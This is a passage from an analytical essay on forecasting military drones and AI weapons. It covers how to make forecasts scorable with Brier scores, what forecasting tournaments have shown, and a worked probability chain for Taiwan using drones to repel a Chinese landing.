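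An army that owns 100,000 piloted drones with cameras and suitable processors could give them all a new ability through a software update, and a forecaster who counts deliveries would miss the change. The advantage can also disappear if the enemy updates its own software or changes how its vehicles look.

However, military AI software may spread faster than the ability to use it well, because its performance depends on data. Russia and Ukraine have years of combat video with which to train software to recognise each other's vehicles, but Taiwan has no such record of Chinese landing craft under fire. Another army could copy a Ukrainian model in minutes and find that it performs poorly over water, in fog or against decoys missing from its training data.

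AI is also changing faster than small drones did, so evidence about it becomes outdated sooner. But progress is uneven. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Following a truck that a pilot has marked is easy to verify, because the drone either hits the truck or misses. Deciding whether a soldier is trying to surrender is much harder to check, so progress on the first task is weak evidence about the second.

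### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Weapons would seem to be a clear example.

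The obvious objection is that Ukraine adopted FPV drones in a small fraction of the time that the 2025 essay would suggest. Hobbyists were flying fast FPV drones years before the invasion, but no large army had bought them in bulk. Within about two years of the invasion, Ukraine was making them by the million.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because Ukraine's organisations changed too. The army set up drone units, built a system for verifying strikes on video and bought from new firms. The remaining limits also look organisational. Trained crews are scarce, and the country's leaders were slow to prepare for jet-powered Shaheds. Ukraine therefore supports the claim that organisations determine the pace, but it also shows that they can move very quickly when delay gets people killed.

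Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine to explain such limits. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, they next ask whether the trials can be made faster. For an army at war, combat serves as the trial. Soldiers find out within days whether a drone works, and commanders have less patience for a two-year budget cycle.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme is the peacetime comparison. The Belfer Center at Harvard noted that the Defense Innovation Unit had reported being on track to deliver the planned thousands of systems by August 2025. DefenseScoop found that the military had received only hundreds by then. The forecast was wrong even though it came from the people with the best information and concerned machines that mostly existed already. The same kind of weapon can spread very differently in war and in peace, so a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out whether it is for wartime or peacetime.

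### How to write a forecast that can fail

A forecast should name the class of weapon. "Drones" could mean a Reaper or a $500 quadcopter, and "AI weapons" is even vaguer. Kott and Perconti distinguish a component, a complete system and the ability it gives its user. Image-recognition software is a component, a Molniya drone that carries it is a system, and hitting moving trucks through jamming is an ability. Their experts often had to guess which of these a forecaster had meant.

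A forecast should also give a date. Kott and Perconti thought the predictions in a 1992 study by the strategist Andrew Krepinevich were prescient, but they had to leave the study out because it set no time limit. They rejected another study, which named the year 2020, because its predictions were too broad to check.

Forecasters need to decide in advance how a forecast will be judged, using a measure that outsiders can check. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number of systems delivered under the Replicator programme is classified, and that supporters now say the programme succeeded in its broader aim of changing how the Pentagon buys weapons. They may be right, but a forecast can't be scored against a goal that is adjusted after the result.

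McAuliffe called the large-scale use of fully autonomous drones "plausible" within a few years. A version that others could score might read: "There is a 40 percent chance that, by the end of 2029, investigators will publish an examination of at least 50 wrecked drones from one month of fighting and find that more than half could choose targets without an operator." The probability is invented, and wreckage is an imperfect sample, but people who disagreed about this forecast would know what evidence to look for.

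Forecasters should give separate probabilities for capability, adoption and effect. Kott and Perconti argue that technology and the politics of using it "deserve to be forecasted separately". Separate probabilities also let readers see where two analysts disagree. The Gillis agreed with Hammes that cheap drones could fly, but disagreed with him about what large numbers of them would achieve.

Forecasts should consider countermeasures in a separate step, because forecasters otherwise tend to imagine the new weapon against today's enemy. It helps to estimate how well the weapon will perform when the enemy first meets it and again a year later. In Ukraine, performance differed between these two points for the TB2, radio-controlled FPVs and the propeller-driven Shahed.

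Finally, the forecaster should name in advance the signs that would change the estimate, because this makes evidence against it harder to explain away. Kott and Perconti cite a 2015 study by Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein, which found, according to its title, that frequent revisions improve accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst in 2027 is asked whether a new drone that finds tanks by itself will cause at least a quarter of the enemy's tank losses in the first year of a war that starts in 2032. The numbers here are invented, and each probability assumes that the previous steps have already happened.

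| Step | Army at peace until 2032 | Army already at war from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The drone passes realistic tests by 2030 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The army then fields at least 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The drone still works after the enemy adapts | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| It then causes a quarter of tank losses | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All four steps | 0.11 | 0.23 |

The last row is the product of the four numbers above it. For the army at peace, 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.108, or about 11 percent. For the army already fighting another enemy before 2032, the product is 0.227, or about 23 percent. War roughly doubles the chance because the army buys more readily and learns to get around countermeasures. If the analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance of that earlier war, the overall forecast is 0.2 × 0.227 + 0.8 × 0.108, or about 13 percent.

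Even when each step looks fairly likely or at least possible, the combined probability can be low. This is a useful correction for enthusiasts, who often assume that a successful test will change the battlefield. Sceptics can misuse the same arithmetic, because adding steps can make almost anything look unlikely and a chain describes only one route to the result. If three different designs each had an independent 10.8 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 29 percent. In Ukraine, drones first beat jamming with fibre-optic cable, a route that a chain requiring autonomy would have left out.

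### Keeping score

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared differences for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score.

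If the drone does cause a quarter of tank losses, the forecast of 0.108 scores (1 − 0.108)², or 0.80, and the forecast of 0.227 scores 0.60. If it does not, they score 0.01 and 0.05. Both forecasters score poorly if the event happens and well if it doesn't, so one event cannot show which was better.

Many forecasts can show which of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose each forecaster gives a single probability for all of 100 similar questions, and one probability is higher than the other. If the event happens in 23 cases, the higher forecast has the better average score, 0.18 against 0.19 (lower is better). If it happens in 11 cases, the lower forecast does better, 0.10 against 0.11. These gaps are small even over 100 questions, and nobody has 100 comparable new weapons to forecast.

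### What forecasting tournaments have shown

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament in which teams answered hundreds of questions about world politics and economics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

In the Good Judgment Project, the top 2 percent of forecasters, whom Tetlock called "superforecasters", mostly kept their lead the following year, which luck alone would not explain. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. People did better in teams, and those who frequently revised their forecasts tended to be the most accurate. Averaging many forecasts and then moving the average further from 50 percent also helped.

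These findings support the advice to put numbers on forecasts, score them and revise them. They are weaker evidence that anyone can forecast weapons ten years ahead, because most of the questions closed within about a year. In Tetlock's earlier study of experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose an analyst gives each of 20 weapons a 1 percent chance of transforming war, and a rival gives each of them 5 percent. Even if the rival is right, there is a 36 percent chance that none of the weapons will transform war, in which case the first analyst gets the better score. The difference between 1 and 5 percent matters a great deal to a defence ministry, but decades of scoring might not show which analyst is right.

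Superforecasters have also done badly on AI. In a 2022 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this an average probability of about 2 percent, and the experts about 9 percent. AI systems did it in July 2025. Skill at forecasting elections and treaties evidently did not transfer to a field moving this fast, and the experts were less wrong. One question is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

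Tournaments could still help if the organisers broke long forecasts into short ones, since nobody can score a claim about wars in 2035 for nine years. A ministry could ask each month how many jet drones Russia will launch, what share Ukraine will stop and what an FPV drone will cost. Within a year, the answers would show which analysts understand the contest between drones and defences, but not whether they can foresee a weapon nobody has built.

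### Drones in a war over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. In 2024 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. The CNAS report *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) adapts the idea so that Taiwan could defend itself without American help.

Their plan has four layers. Between 80 and 40 kilometres from the coast, long-range one-way drones, drone boats, underwater drones and missiles would attack the fleet. From 40 to 5 kilometres, drones would strike the landing craft while sea mines slowed them. FPVs and guided rockets would cover the last 5 kilometres, and mines and small drones would cover the beach.

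The report says that Taiwan "could" defeat a landing this way, but a War on the Rocks article by the same authors says the drones "would stop" an invasion on the beaches. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a CNAS report they had helped write two years earlier, concluded that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan and that China was better placed to use them. These claims are compatible because the newer plan also relies on mines and missiles, but a reader could easily take away three different forecasts.

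A version that can be scored might read, "If China attempts a full landing in 2029 or 2030, Taiwan will have at least 50,000 one-way drones with trained crews, and China will hold no beachhead after 30 days." The 50,000 figure is one interpretation of the plan's "tens of thousands".

Most of the parts needed for this capability exist. Ukrainian drone boats have sunk Russian warships, and Pettyjohn and Campbell point to cheap Ukrainian software for terminal guidance. The outer layer is less certain, because drones there would have to find ships by themselves in rough seas and heavy jamming. A forecaster might give the capability a probability of 0.85.

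**Adoption** is the weakest step. Taiwan can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and aims for 180,000 by 2028. Its drone industry grew by nearly 80 percent in value between 2023 and 2024. If the number of drones grew at that rate, going from 10,000 to 180,000 would take about five years, and Taiwan would miss its target by two years or more. Pettyjohn and Campbell give two inconsistent figures for Ukraine's output, about 200,000 a month and 4.5 million in 2025, but both are far higher than Taiwan's.

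Politics may slow purchases further. AsiaOne's *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026) describes the government's plan to buy about 210,000 drones over six years for T$210 billion. That averages 35,000 drones a year at about T$1 million each, or more than $30,000. The opposition, which controls parliament, wanted to limit spending to T$40 billion a year. A senior opposition lawmaker argued that drones bought in one huge purchase would quickly become outdated. The defence minister replied that the government would buy every year and upgrade regularly, and that it already planned to spend T$42.1 billion in 2027.

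Taiwan's legislature adopted the opposition's approach, with a spending limit of T$240 billion that it can raise, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). This is slightly more than the government asked for, but analysts in Focus Taiwan's *New drone act could slow Taiwan military procurement* (2026) warn that yearly budget negotiations could delay procurement. *Taiwan seeks $4.6bn supplementary defence budget for drones, missiles* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a week after the vote, the cabinet proposed a further T$145.7 billion for 2026, partly for drones.

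Wes Hutto, writing for the Modern War Institute, calls the plan operationally brilliant but politically unrealistic. He argues that armed forces buy fighter jets and warships partly to look like the forces of a sovereign state, and that Taiwan's parties disagree even about whether China is a threat. He also doubts that people who remember martial law would accept organising the island as an armed camp. The August vote weakens his argument about the parties, since they agreed to spend heavily on drones. His point about the armed forces stands until they change what they train for. A 0.4 probability that Taiwan will have 50,000 drones and crews by the end of 2028 seems fair.

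The wartime column in the earlier example does not help much for Taiwan. Ukraine had years to build its drone industry while it fought, and it had land borders with friendly countries. Taiwan would face missile strikes on its factories and probably a blockade, and the landing might come within weeks. Its armed forces would mostly fight with what they had bought in peacetime, when organisations move slowly.

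China would bombard the island before the landing, and Pettyjohn and Campbell expect Taiwan's forces to hide and survive rather than try to stop the missiles. The invasion fleet would defend itself with fighters, jammers, decoys and false heat sources. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 drones similar to the Shahed, together with 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, could damage about ten ships, while the drones alone would hit two or three.

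Hutto puts Taiwan's recent Harpoon purchase at 400 missiles, enough for eight such raids. Those raids would damage about 80 ships if every missile survived the bombardment and China learned nothing between raids. China has more than 140 major surface warships, besides its landing ships and the civilian vessels it would use. The outer layer would therefore reduce the fleet but not stop it, and would run short of missiles before drones.

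Ukraine's experience fits the last 5 kilometres better. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect waves of about 20 landing craft, which take about ten minutes to cover that distance. If one FPV in ten hits, hitting each craft once would take 200 launches in ten minutes, or about 100 crews flying two drones each. That is possible with trained crews in the right place, and much easier if software can take over from the pilots. A forecaster might give a probability of 0.5 that enough drones get through to disable a quarter of the landing craft.

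**Effect.** No army has attempted a landing against large numbers of precision weapons, so there is no past case to start from. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that the Chinese navy can carry only 19,000 troops in one trip. A larger force would need several crossings, and ships lost early could not make the later ones. If the drones disable a quarter of the landing craft, a 0.6 probability that the landing fails is defensible, though this is the least certain of the four numbers.

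The chain gives 0.85 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 10 percent. The chance that an invasion would fail is higher, because mines, missiles, bad weather or American forces could defeat it without 50,000 drones. The 10 percent figure is also not a reason to reject the drones. Once Taiwan has them and the crews, the last two steps give 30 percent, and what matters to its government is how much that improves on its chances without them.

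The table lists signs that should change the estimate.

| Step | Raise it if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Drones hit moving ships in a jammed exercise at sea | Tests take place only in calm water without jamming |
| Adoption | Taiwan makes more than 60,000 drones in 2027 | It makes fewer than 20,000, or parliament delays the 2027 money |
| Countermeasures | Taiwan launches its counter-drone network on time | China fits its landing craft with guns and jammers designed to stop drones |
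| Effect | Independent war games with realistic losses find that landings fail | Chinese exercises land troops quickly in many places at once |

The counter-drone network matters because Chinese drones would hunt Taiwan's crews. Officials expect to launch its critical systems by the end of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Defense officials target 2027 for integrated counter-drone network* (2026). If Taiwan produces more than 60,000 drones in 2027, a forecaster might raise the probability of adoption from 0.4 to 0.6, which would raise the probability of the whole chain to 15 percent. If it produces fewer than 20,000, the forecaster might cut adoption to 0.2 and the chain to 5 percent.

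If the drones deter China from invading, nobody will be able to score the last two steps, but analysts can check Taiwan's production, stocks and training every year, with or without a war.
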